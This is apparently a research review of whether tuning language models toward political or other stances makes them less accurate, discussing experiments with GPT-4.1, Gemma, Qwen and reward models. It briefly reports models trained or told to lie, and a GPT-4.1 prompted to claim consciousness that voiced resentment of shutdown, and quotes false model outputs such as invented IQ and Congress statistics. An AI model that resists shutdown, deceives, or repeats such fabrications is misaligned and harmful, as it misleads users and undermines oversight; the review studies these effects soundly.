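This supports the idea that refusal and factual accuracy share some internal components. But the researchers changed the model's truthfulness and observed the effect on refusal. The critics' claim is about the effect of refusal on truthfulness, so testing it would require training a model to refuse more and then counting its factual errors.

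A model that answers a question instead of refusing doesn't necessarily answer accurately. As an example of a more truthful response, the paper shows a model giving crime rates for six racial and ethnic groups instead of declining to answer. All six figures end in either 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model made them up.

### Telling a lost fact from a withheld one

The easiest test is to change the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model then gives the right answer, it must still have had the fact. Slocum and colleagues also told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model kept up the pretence when asked ordinary questions, but did much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. If a politically tuned model behaves the same way, it has probably stopped reporting the fact rather than lost it.

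The test works best with open questions. A model told that it has learned something false may change a "yes" to a "no" even if it has no memory of the right answer, but it is much less likely to arrive at a specific answer such as 350°F that way. The test also requires a prompt that doesn't supply the answer. When the prompt for the falsely trained Gemma included the true information, the model's score on one version of the capitals task rose from 64 to 94 out of 96, but it could have been relying on the prompt instead of its memory.

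Retraining can recover facts that a new prompt doesn't, but the training material must leave out the facts being tested, or the model could relearn them. Suppose a politically tuned model gets 100 facts wrong that it used to know. A researcher briefly retrains it on neutral questions about other subjects, and it then gets 70 of the 100 right. The neutral questions didn't contain those answers, so the model must still have had most of them. The other 30 may be lost, but this test doesn't prove it, because a different method might recover them.

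By this standard, the evidence for withheld knowledge is strongest for the model told to lie, because editing its weights restored the right answers. The shop model and the one trained on risky financial material probably kept their knowledge too, since each made claims at odds with its own apparent beliefs. Most of the warm models probably did as well. Prompting them to be cold, or retraining them on the cold conversations, would be a good way to check.

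The most likely cases of lost knowledge are the false accounts of past events that models maintained when challenged repeatedly and that the stricter probe failed to catch. Models may also lose facts after learning similar new ones. It isn't certain that knowledge was lost in either case, and the model that chose 450°F could still recall the usual advice.

The effect of political tuning therefore probably depends on the training material. A few hundred slanted answers are more like the warm conversations, and any errors they cause may disappear with a different prompt or a little neutral retraining. Training on thousands of documents that repeat the same false election result could make the model lose the real one, which it would then need to relearn.

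## Experiments that tune models to the left or the right

Researchers have often trained language models to take a political side, but they have mostly measured how far the models' answers shifted politically and seldom whether they stayed accurate. Graham and colleagues come closest to measuring both. They fine-tuned 22 versions of GPT-4.1, including some politically balanced ones and one trained on deliberate falsehoods, and tested whether the training had damaged the models in some broader ways.

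### Two hundred economics answers

Each of the 200 economics questions in the main experiment came with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all written in the same academic style. One question is about what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. According to the right-leaning answer, taxes on capital and company profits discourage investment, and taxing consumption is better. According to the left-leaning answer, a progressive system has to tax capital and wealth because the rich own so much of them, and well-designed systems can do so without massive avoidance. The balanced answer covers the trade-off between efficiency and fairness.

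These answers contain factual claims as well as opinions. For example, how much investment a capital tax drives away is an empirical question, and the two slanted sets lean toward opposite answers. Training on either set gives a model a selective picture of the research along with a set of preferences.

After four passes through the data, Graham and colleagues questioned the models on ten subjects that the training hadn't covered, such as criminal justice, medicine and education. An unaltered GPT-4.1 acted as judge and scored the lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a question p is

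Δ(p) = tuned model's average score on p − original model's average score on p

If the original model's answers to a question about prison sentences average 0.60 and the right-tuned model's average 0.32, the shift is −0.28, a move to the right. Across all the questions, the average shift was −0.19 for the right-tuned model and +0.17 for the left-tuned one. These shifts are large, since a model that starts near the middle of the scale can move only about 0.5 in either direction. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

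A model can also pick up a political lean from training material with a practical purpose. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the voice of a diversity-minded HR consultant, moved it by +0.15, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics material did.

The balanced version also moved to the right, by about 0.05 on average, apparently because even balanced economics seems slightly conservative next to GPT-4.1's usual answers. Measured from the balanced version instead of the original, the right-tuned model moved by about 0.15 and the left-tuned model by about 0.25.

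Because the judge might have its own political lean, Graham and colleagues also ran two tests without a judge. In the first, they asked the models to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The right-tuned model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-tuned one 84%. In the second, they compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The original model resembled Democrats slightly more than Republicans, by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning training widened the gap to 0.072, while right-leaning training narrowed it to 0.008. By this measure, the "right-wing" model was centrist, so even a thorough test of its accuracy would be weak evidence about a model as far right as a party activist.

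The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. After the same training, the right-tuned version shifted by −0.04 and the left-tuned version by +0.09. The balanced version shifted by −0.06, further right than the right-tuned one. On the two-option questions, the right-tuned version did move furthest right, so the training had some of the intended effect. But if the right-tuned version had made more factual errors than the balanced one, it would have been hard to attribute the difference to right-wing ideology.

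### Five examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also tried to get the same shift without training. They put five randomly chosen training examples in a system prompt and told the unaltered GPT-4.1 to continue with the same style, perspective and values on every topic. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did, for both sides. On the other ten subjects, it worked only for the left. (The fine-tuning figures here come from the appendix and differ slightly from the headline ones.)

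| Examples | Shift from five examples in the prompt | Shift from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Left-leaning | +0.15 | +0.21 |

A related experiment diluted the training data with an equal number of ordinary questions on topics such as programming. The left-tuned model kept about half of its shift, but the right-tuned model lost nearly all of it. Graham and colleagues think this happened because the original model leaned left, so right-leaning training had to work against that lean.

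These experiments measured only ideology, but they support the worry that a right-leaning model may lose more factual knowledge just because it needs more training. A prompt is nearly enough to make GPT-4.1 lean left, but making it lean right requires fine-tuning with less diluted data.

### Arithmetic, delusions and invented statistics

Three of the tests are relevant to the quality of the models' answers as well as their politics. The "business" versions in the table trained on 62 practical questions about finance and pricing instead of the 200 academic ones.

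| Version of GPT-4.1 | Arithmetic problems solved | Pushback against delusions (0 to 1) | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.74 | 0% |
| Balanced economics | 94.8% | 0.74 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 94.5% | 0.82 | 1% |
| Right-leaning economics | 94.1% | 0.82 | 28% |
| Balanced business | 95.1% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Left-leaning business | 94.4% | 0.73 | 0% |
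| Right-leaning business | 94.7% | 0.51 | 8% |
| False claims about food safety | 78.4% | 0.10 | 69% |

The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K and include the numbers needed to solve them. A model could therefore forget how a hundred senators voted and still get the same score. None of the paper's 15 appendices tests factual recall either, so the paper can't show whether the models lost facts or began to invent them.

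The delusion test is more relevant to the question, because a good answer has to correct a false belief. It consists of 40 messages from users with dangerous ideas, such as skipping chemotherapy. The left- and right-leaning economics models both pushed back more than the original model did. If the tuning had made them less truthful in general, they should have pushed back less. Their academic tone may explain the result, since a model trained to talk about classical music like a snobbish professor scored 0.81.

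The right-leaning business model is an exception, scoring 0.51, well below its balanced counterpart and lower than a model trained on slanted supplement marketing. Graham and colleagues trained each version only once and used only 40 messages, so this could be chance. In a third set of economics answers, written in the friendly style of a chatbot, the right-leaning version pushed back more than the balanced one (0.78 versus 0.71). Even so, the business experiment is worth repeating, because a real company is more likely to train a model on that kind of material.

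For the last column, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and a judge marked each answer as extreme or not. An extreme answer can be free of false statements, but some of the paper's examples make factual claims, and a few of those look like hallucinations.

A right-leaning, chatbot-style model trained only on economics was asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray. Its answer included the claim that genes account for "about 70-80%" of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white people. The original model gave a dismissive answer to the same question. No study has established such a figure, and Graham and colleagues describe claims of this kind as pseudoscience.

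Another model was trained on 100 short answers about music from a conservative persona who prefers country to hip-hop and thinks children should start with Johnny Cash. When the model was asked about Jewish people, its answer included the claim that they make up 2% of the country "and 40% of Congress". The real share of Congress is about 6%. The music answers could not have taught the model this number, so it probably came with the persona, much as extra medical errors came with the warm persona in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

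These examples make it more plausible that ideological tuning causes errors on subjects the tuning didn't cover. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them to illustrate extremism and didn't check the other answers for accuracy. They are also a poor basis for comparing left-tuned and right-tuned models. The left-tuned model's most quoted answer defends violent revolution and says that nonviolent movements "often achieve only symbolic gains", a disputed reading of history. But the user had asked for the strongest case for violence, so the user wanted a one-sided answer.

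On 85 prompts designed to draw out right-wing extremism, the average extremity score was 0.09 for the original model and 0.28 for both the right-leaning economics model and the balanced one. When the researchers repeated the test with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.26 higher than the original and the balanced one 0.15 higher. Fine-tuning on dry economics therefore accounts for a good part of the increase, whichever side the answers favoured.

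### Slanted answers and false ones

The food-safety experiment separates slant from falsehood better than the political ones do. It used three sets of answers to the same 100 questions, one of which was about how temperature affects bacteria in food. The scientific answer to that question explains growth rates in technical language. The wellness answer also gives accurate advice, but in the style of a lifestyle magazine, with terms like "wholesome" and "food integrity". The pseudoscientific answer claims that the official danger zone for storing food is more flexible than people are told, and recommends relying on the senses over a thermometer.

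The model trained on accurate wellness answers solved 94.5% of the arithmetic problems, almost exactly as many as the original model. But its score for pushing back against delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the trained model replied with sympathy, whereas the original corrected the mistake. A judge also rated the trained model's answers as more credulous in every subject tested, including history and gardening. Changing the tone of accurate training data was enough to make the model less likely to correct people.

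False answers did far more damage, even though the training dealt only with food. The model trained on them lost 16.2 points in arithmetic and went along with nearly every delusion. It told a user who was skipping insulin that the pancreas "remembers its true ancient function" when the body's energy pathways are clear. In a conversation about the Tiananmen Square massacre, it misstated history and invented a source, citing Chinese friends and suggesting that perhaps only a few dozen people had died.

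The harm could come from ideology as well as from falsehoods in the training data, because the pseudoscientific answers also express an ideology of sorts, in which scientists and the food industry mislead people and people should trust their bodies. Graham and colleagues tested only three of the four kinds of training data needed to separate the two effects.

| | True or defensible answers | False answers |
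|---|---|---|
| No ideological slant | Balanced economics: no harm to arithmetic or pushback | Not tested |
| Ideological slant | Left- and right-leaning economics: no harm to arithmetic, more pushback | Pseudoscientific food safety: severe harm to both |

The missing comparison set might contain wrong boiling points and capital cities, written in the style of a dull textbook. If training on it reduced arithmetic accuracy as much as training on the pseudoscience did, falsehood would be enough to explain the damage. If it reduced accuracy much less, the conspiratorial outlook would be a better explanation. The experiment would also need false answers that favour the left and others that favour the right, because pseudoscience about food is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

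Real partisan text tends to mix all of these. A campaign speech may combine sound statistics, selective ones and a few that are wrong. The economics results are therefore most relevant to a careful developer who checks every training example, while the food results show the risk of training without those checks.

### Larger collections of partisan text

The slanted economics training was also very light, with 200 answers repeated over four passes, or 800 training examples in all. Gekhman and colleagues' model was trained on roughly 31,000 to 61,000 examples before it began to lose known facts. The comparison is rough because each economics answer is a paragraph that may contain several claims, but 800 examples are unlikely to overwrite much of what a model knows. Experiments with more text would be a better test of whether slanted training makes models lose facts.

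Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues had already found that training on openly political material shifts a model's views on other subjects. Their work also showed that about 100 examples can be enough to give a model a slant. Agiza and colleagues used far more material for PoliTune, collecting 9,000 posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and 11,000 from left-leaning forums on Reddit. Another model wrote an instruction for each post so that the post could serve as the answer. Fine-tuning on this material moved two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, left or right as intended.

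Agiza and colleagues measured the change by giving the models the Political Compass test and having GPT-4 rate the lean of their answers to a few prompts, such as one asking their opinion of Donald Trump. They didn't test the models' factual knowledge, but they warn that disorganised social media posts can make a model's output unreliable. Their sample answers support this. The left-tuned Mistral described itself as a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it".

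Agiza and colleagues then had a larger model turn the posts into well-structured answers, paired each with an answer from the opposing side, and trained on the pairs. These models shifted in the same political direction as the ones trained on the raw posts, but their answers were longer and more coherent. Both kinds of training aimed at the same ideology, so ideology can't explain the difference, which probably came from the quality of the writing or the training method.

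A coherent answer may still be inaccurate. One of the improved answers opposes the death penalty partly because it "fails to deter crime", which presents one side of a dispute among researchers as settled. Neither a test of writing quality nor a general knowledge test that avoided politics would detect this.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to teach models finer ideological distinctions. They fine-tuned three open models, mainly on statements by American politicians, making a separate version for each of five positions from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning clearly widened the broad differences. On the Political Compass test, the average economic gap between the progressive and centrist versions grew from 2.44 points with prompting alone to 7.38. Neighbouring positions, such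 as progressive and ordinary left-wing, were harder to tell apart.

Paschalides and colleagues trained their models partly on identifying the policy area and legislative subjects of bills in Congress, for which the Congressional Research Service had already recorded the correct labels. They used this task only for training. They could also have had the tuned and original models label new bills, which would have shown whether a conservative version labeled legislation less accurately than a progressive one. Their tests had the models rank political statements, take political quizzes and decide which bills to co-sponsor, all of which measure ideology. They chose the least random output setting to "minimize hallucinations", but didn't count how many remained.

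The clearest damage to quality appeared in an experiment with no political training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to name a favourite sports team. One copy trained on 98 examples with teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 with teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

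Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear shift to the left or right. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both tuned copies occasionally rated it 1. They also supported gun rights and abortion more strongly than the original did. When Terry asked them to explain their ratings, they often contradicted themselves or went off topic. After giving gay marriage a 1, the southern copy sometimes defended the rating and sometimes said it should have been a 9. The coastal copy was more incoherent overall, and once explained its support for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection."

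Ideology is an unlikely cause, because neither copy had acquired a recognisable one. Training about a hundred times on the same question is a more likely cause, and Terry suggests that the wider spread of political answers may itself be a symptom of incoherence. Each set of teams had only one training run, so the difference between the two copies could easily be due to chance.

Nonsense about tacos isn't much of a hallucination, since nobody would believe it. But if the same training made the model's answers to factual questions more varied, the model would give wrong dates and names that sound plausible. Terry's nine questions were all about political attitudes, so they couldn't show whether this happens.

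### Training a model to be even-handed

Developers can also train a model to be even-handed, which is itself a stance. If that made the model as inaccurate as partisan training did, the problem would be training a model to take any stance, not just a partisan one.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat matching subjects from opposite sides of politics alike. They illustrate the bias they wanted to remove with an example from GPT-5.5. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed many harms, including the cover-up of sexual abuse and support for colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of certain laws and movements. The difference can be unfair even if neither answer contains a false statement, and a reader who sees only one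 answer will probably not notice it.

Their method scores two things. Sentiment consistency is high if a model frames both sides in the same way, and helpfulness consistency is high if it gives each request a proper answer. Training for only one of them would backfire. A model can frame everything alike by hedging on every question, and it can be helpful to everyone by adopting whatever view the user's request implies. For the prompts that train balanced framing, the reward is therefore a product:

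reward = (score for balanced framing) × (score for helpfulness)

An answer that scores zero for helpfulness earns nothing, however balanced it is.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |

The training used about 1,000 prompts, and its effects spread to other tasks, as those of partisan training do. For example, the original model's choices between outcomes implicitly gave more weight to the lives of white people than to those of other racial groups. The trained model's choices came much closer to weighting them equally.

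Phan and colleagues report that the training preserved the model's overall helpfulness, which is encouraging, but a helpful answer can still be wrong. A model that invented one flattering statistic about Barack Obama and another about Ronald Reagan could score well on both helpfulness and even-handedness. The training also discourages hedging, and sometimes an answer needs a hedge to be accurate. If economists' estimates of an effect vary widely, a model trained not to hedge may state one of them as fact.

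The version of GPT-4.1 trained on balanced economics answers did about as well as the original in arithmetic and exactly as well against delusions, so the training didn't noticeably hurt its performance on either measure.

### Political roles set by a prompt

Telling a model to play a political role can change its answers on the subject in question more than training does. On new economics questions, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on a scale where lower scores are further right. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers lowered the score to 0.31, while a prompt describing a free-market economist lowered it to 0.19. The left-wing prompt, however, shifted answers less than the left-wing training did.

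Paschalides and colleagues found a similar case in their co-sponsorship test, which placed models on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on the bills they chose. Progressive members of Congress averaged 0.114. Llama-3 scored 0.111 when prompted to act as a progressive, but 0.263 after fine-tuning, closer to the ordinary left.

A model playing a role may exaggerate it. Graham and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to pretend to be conscious, and it expressed attitudes such as resenting shutdown in 82.3% of answers. When they instead fine-tuned the model to say it was conscious, it expressed such attitudes in 31.5%. If political roles work the same way, a model prompted to act as a "conservative" or a "socialist" may give a caricature, including the false beliefs that side is best known for.

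Debevc and colleagues gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families roles from each corner of the Political Compass and a centrist role, varying the wording many times. They asked the models to detect hate speech and to classify the sentiment of text about various topics. In the hate-speech task, the role made only a modest difference compared with the size of the model or the group under attack. In the sentiment task, agreement was highest when the model had no role or a centrist one, which suggests that a partisan role can make a model read text less reliably.

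These tasks are closer to weighing evidence than to recalling facts, and hate speech is a poor test of accuracy because the left and the right disagree about what counts as hate speech. Judging whether a news story is true would be a more relevant test. Debevc and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who traced political bias from a model's pretraining text to its performance at detecting misinformation. That bias came from training, so the finding doesn't show that a prompt would have the same effect.

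The closest evidence on factual accuracy is still from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that prompting a model to be warm could make it less accurate when the user stated a wrong belief. A researcher could run a political version of that test without any training, by telling the same model to be a conservative, a socialist or neither, having users state mistaken beliefs that are popular on each side, and counting how often the model corrects them. If the conservative corrected only the left's mistakes and the socialist only the right's, the total number of errors might hardly change, even though each role had made the model less accurate for users who shared its politics.

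## Whether training for truth moves a model's politics

Most experiments so far changed a model's politics and then, at best, checked its accuracy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained models to tell true statements from false ones, then tested the models' politics, and found that nearly all of them favoured left-wing statements. This is the closest thing to experimental support for the view that accuracy already leans one way politically.

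### Reward models trained on facts

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that language models leaned further left after fine-tuning. But developers usually fine-tune a model to be helpful, harmless and truthful all at once, so it was hard to tell which aim caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues isolated the effect of truthfulness by training reward models, which score text instead of writing it.

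They used four sets of training data: TruthfulQA, a set of science questions called SciQ, a set of claims about Wikipedia subjects called FEVER, and about 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each training example paired a true statement with a false one. Reward models usually learn from such pairs by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_true − r_false)

Here r is the score the model gives a statement, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the true statement scores 1.2 and the false one 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the true statement's score up and the false one's down.

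Fulay and colleagues built their reward models from Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. They paired three sizes of Pythia with four datasets and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different portions of the data.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-wing statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-wing statement is that government subsidies for clean energy waste taxpayers' money. They counted a reward model as left-leaning if it gave the left-wing statements a higher average score. This method doesn't require a model to answer a questionnaire, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures reward models' opinions in the same way.

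The truth-trained models scored left-wing statements higher on average than right-wing ones in 11 of the 12 combinations. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. The 11 results are weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, because every combination used the same family of models and the same political statements, and a flaw in either would affect all of them.

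Larger models usually leaned further left, and Gurgurov and colleagues found the same trend among chat models in 14 languages. One possible explanation is that larger models have more knowledge, and that more knowledge makes a model more left-wing. Another is that a small model may barely capture what a political statement means, so the warning from Debevc and colleagues about scores near the centre applies here too. Training could also account for some of the difference between the Pythia models, since Fulay and colleagues adjusted every weight in the smallest one but used low-rank add-ons for the two larger ones.

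### Whether the facts lean left

The simplest explanation is that left-wing views are more often true, so a model that learns to recognise truth will lean left. Hagendorff (2025) makes the strongest form of this argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, claiming that training a model to be honest and harmless must give it a left-wing lean. He argues that an honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, who are more common on the far right. A harmless model will avoid prejudice and exclusion, which are progressive concerns, while its developers don't instruct it to honour authority, loyalty or tradition.

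Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness may well be right, but it concerns values and doesn't show whether accurate answers lean left. On honesty, Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues and suggests that their models moved left because the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health matches the liberal position. If so, the lean should be strongest on those subjects.

Fulay and colleagues broke their results down by topic. Each figure below combines their estimate of the general lean with their adjustment for that topic. A positive number means the truth-trained models preferred the right-wing statements.

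| Topic | Average score for right-wing statements minus left-wing ones |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 |

The lean is modest on climate change, absent on healthcare and strongest on labour unions, where no scientific consensus favours one side. The models also scored right-wing statements about the death penalty higher, although no set of science questions could show that executing murderers is right. Hagendorff's explanation fits the three ordinary reward models better, since they leaned left on climate change more than on any other listed topic, but those models learned from people's preferences rather than from a set of facts.

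Many of the political statements also have no truth value. For example, "A woman should have the right to choose whether to have an abortion" and the statement paired with it, that abortion should be illegal, are both moral claims. A model trained to score facts must still score both, but its training doesn't specify what those scores should be.

Fulay and colleagues also didn't measure an increase in left-wing bias, although Hagendorff describes their result as showing that pushing models to be more truthful *increases* it. They had no "before" figure, because a pretrained model has no reward scores. They also didn't train any reward models for an unrelated purpose, such as preferring grammatical sentences, so the lean could be a side effect of fine-tuning itself, like the questionnaire shifts that Kamal and colleagues found. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces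 more political bias than training for something else.

Reversing the training labels would be an easy control. If a reward model leans left because it learned to prefer true statements, one trained to prefer the *false* statement in each pair should lean right. If that model also leaned left, the lean would have some other cause.

### Other sources of the lean

Openly political content in the training data is unlikely to explain the models' leftward lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets with a list of political keywords and checked the results by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset touched on politics. Hardly any of this took a side, though one science question had "human actions" as the answer to what is mainly to blame for recent global warming. Before training the models, they removed the political examples they had found. A separate search with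 GPT-3.5 also found very few.

Writing style could also have skewed the models' scores. If false statements in the training data often contain the word "not", and right-wing statements do too, a reward model could learn to penalize "not" and so give right-wing statements lower scores. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program on the same data, using only single words and sequences of two or three words. On the simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, this program showed the same political lean as the reward models, so style probably explains the result there. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the reward models' scores. That rules out most explanations based on particular words, but the program couldn't detect a difference in tone, such as one side's statements sounding more like an encyclopedia.

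Neither check deals with the choice of political statements. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have written more careful or more plausible ones for the left. A small Google model that judged which side each statement belonged to gave left-wing statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but gave right-wing statements an average probability of only 65% of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues noticed that some of the right-wing statements expressed conservative views in language more typical of the left. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result. Statements from real politicians of both parties would be a better test, though they would be harder to match for length and topic.

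The lean could also come from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 175,000 documents from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. They classified 4.5% as left-leaning, 1.8% as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six training sets they examined, including two used for fine-tuning. Pythia could therefore have learned that left-wing statements are more typical of text than right-wing ones. Training it to reward true statements might then partly teach it to reward statements typical of its pretraining text, including opinions.

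This seems the most plausible remaining explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the positions in a model's training text and the model's own positions, averaging 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many unusable answers. Pythia also slightly favoured restricting migration, whereas the truth-trained models preferred left-wing statements about immigration. A correlation across eight issues also can't show that the training text caused the models' positions.

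Researchers also disagree about how far left pretrained models lean. Hagendorff thinks developers introduce the lean during later training. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that pretrained models' policy recommendations also mostly leaned left, though less than those of chat models. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3, an open model, already had the same left-wing positions before fine-tuning.

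Nobody seems to have repeated the truthfulness experiment with other starting models or other political statements. The closest recent work concerns social class. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether fact-checked political claims were true, and varied the job of the person who supposedly posted each claim. Training after pretraining made models from six families better at telling true claims from false ones. Only two of them, both trained with an open method called Tülu 3, became more likely to doubt claims from people with lower-status jobs, and the effect was under one percentage point. One of the two started from the same pretrained Llama model as a version trained by Meta, and Meta's version became more accurate without acquiring that bias.

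The comparison shows that a model can get better at recognising truth with or without picking up a slant, depending on how its developers train it. Judging a line cook's claim more harshly than an accountant's isn't the same as leaning left, but if politics works the same way, the lean that Fulay and colleagues found may come from their method and starting models rather than from truthfulness in general.

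### Which way hallucinations lean

If models lean left before anyone pushes them, the facts they invent might lean left too. *Directional Hallucinations* tested this with 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article. It and three other models then answered the question using only the article, and an automatic checker counted a sentence as a hallucination if the article contradicted it or didn't support it.

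| Model | Share of answer sentences that were hallucinations | Share of hallucinations classified as left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 66.9% |

The three open models hallucinated slightly more often about left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones (22.5% compared with 20.7% for DeepSeek), while GPT-4o mini's rates were almost equal. A second program classified 67.5% of all the hallucinated sentences as left-leaning. For articles from right-leaning sources, the share was still 63.2%.

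The study compares these figures with 50%, the share expected if hallucinations had no political direction. That baseline is too low for the 67.5%, because about 59% of the articles with a left or right label were left-leaning, so hallucinations that simply echoed their sources would also be more than half left-leaning. The 63.2% avoids this problem because it covers only right-leaning articles.

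Both figures depend on the program that labelled the sentences. Its F1 score, which combines how many articles of each kind it finds with how often its labels are right, was 0.74 out of 1. On a test set split evenly between left and right, it recognised 77% of the left-leaning articles and 70% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled 53.4% of all the articles left-leaning. The study argues that this tilt is too small to explain a figure of 67.5%. If the program made the same kinds of mistake on hallucinated sentences, that argument would be good, and correcting for the error rates would raise the left-leaning share to about 80%.

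But the program learned from headlines and the opening text of articles, and the study used it on single sentences. Many hallucinated sentences may have no political content, such as one that gives the wrong day for a vote, and the program still had to label them left or right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 hallucinated sentences have no political content and the program labels three-quarters of those left, while the other 400 split evenly between left and right and the program labels them as accurately as it labels articles. It would then label about 66% of the 1,000 sentences left, almost exactly the study's result, even though the hallucinations had no lean.

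The published figures suggest that something like this could have happened. They imply that the program labeled as left-leaning roughly 70% of the hallucinations about left-leaning articles and 63% of those about right-leaning articles. The gap should probably be larger, since a model that embellishes an article will often embellish it with the same slant. Either these models' inventions have little to do with the article's politics, or the program can't reliably judge the slant of a single sentence.

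An easy test would be to run it on the sentences that the articles did support. If it labeled 67% of those left-leaning too, hallucinations would be no more left-wing than the rest of the models' answers. The study doesn't report the percentage for supported sentences.

The study also measured how uncertain the open models were about each word. Uncertainty was about twice as high in hallucinated sentences as in supported ones, which is consistent with models guessing when they lack the facts. In DeepSeek and Llama, the more uncertain a hallucinated sentence was, the more likely the labelling program was to classify it as left-leaning. Mistral showed no such link. The pattern in DeepSeek and Llama could arise because the models fall back on the opinions they usually express when they lack the facts, or because the labelling program tends to classify vague sentences as left-leaning.

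The leftward drift, if it is real, shows which side the errors favour, not whether ideology causes more of them. Nobody tuned these four models toward an ideology for the study. DeepSeek hallucinated nearly three times as often as GPT-4o mini, but its hallucinations leaned left only slightly more. The models differ in too many ways for that comparison to show much, but it gives no reason to think the lean produced the hallucinations.

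*Directional Hallucinations* suggests a link between right-wing answers and lower accuracy. It cites research by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature in 2025, in which AI systems made more errors when arguing for right-leaning positions, and attributes this to the models working against their own lean. Right-wing arguments in the training text could also contain more false claims for a model to copy. Neither study tuned a model to the right to test these explanations.

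### False claims about a far-right party

A political lean could also affect which false claims a model corrects. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this in German using parties' stated positions on 38 issues in the 2024 European elections. They asked direct questions, such as whether the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls inside the EU (it does). They also asked loaded questions with a false premise that a good answer would point out, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD does not favour those controls.

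GPT-4o did so in 38.1% of its responses, Llama 3 8B in 20.7% and Mistral 7B in 10.4%. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD far more often than false claims about other parties. Lachenmaier and colleagues thought this partly confirmed the widely reported left-wing bias, because GPT-4o seemed to reject claims about the AfD even when it showed little knowledge of the party's position.

Every loaded question contained a false claim, so rejecting that claim was always correct. On this test, GPT-4o was more accurate about the party it was supposedly biased against. It also knew more about that party. The researchers asked six direct questions about each position, three phrased positively and three negatively, and counted the model's knowledge as strong if it got all six right. The third column below is calculated from their published percentages.

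| Party | False claims GPT-4o rejected | Loaded questions where its knowledge was strong | Share of those where it rejected the claim all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 69% | 57% |
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 49% | 52% |
| SPD (centre left) | 26.0% | 31% | 50% |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | 26.1% | 26% | 46% |

GPT-4o treated the four parties fairly similarly when it had good knowledge of their positions. Much of the gap in the second column therefore seems to come from differences in that knowledge rather than from bias against particular parties.

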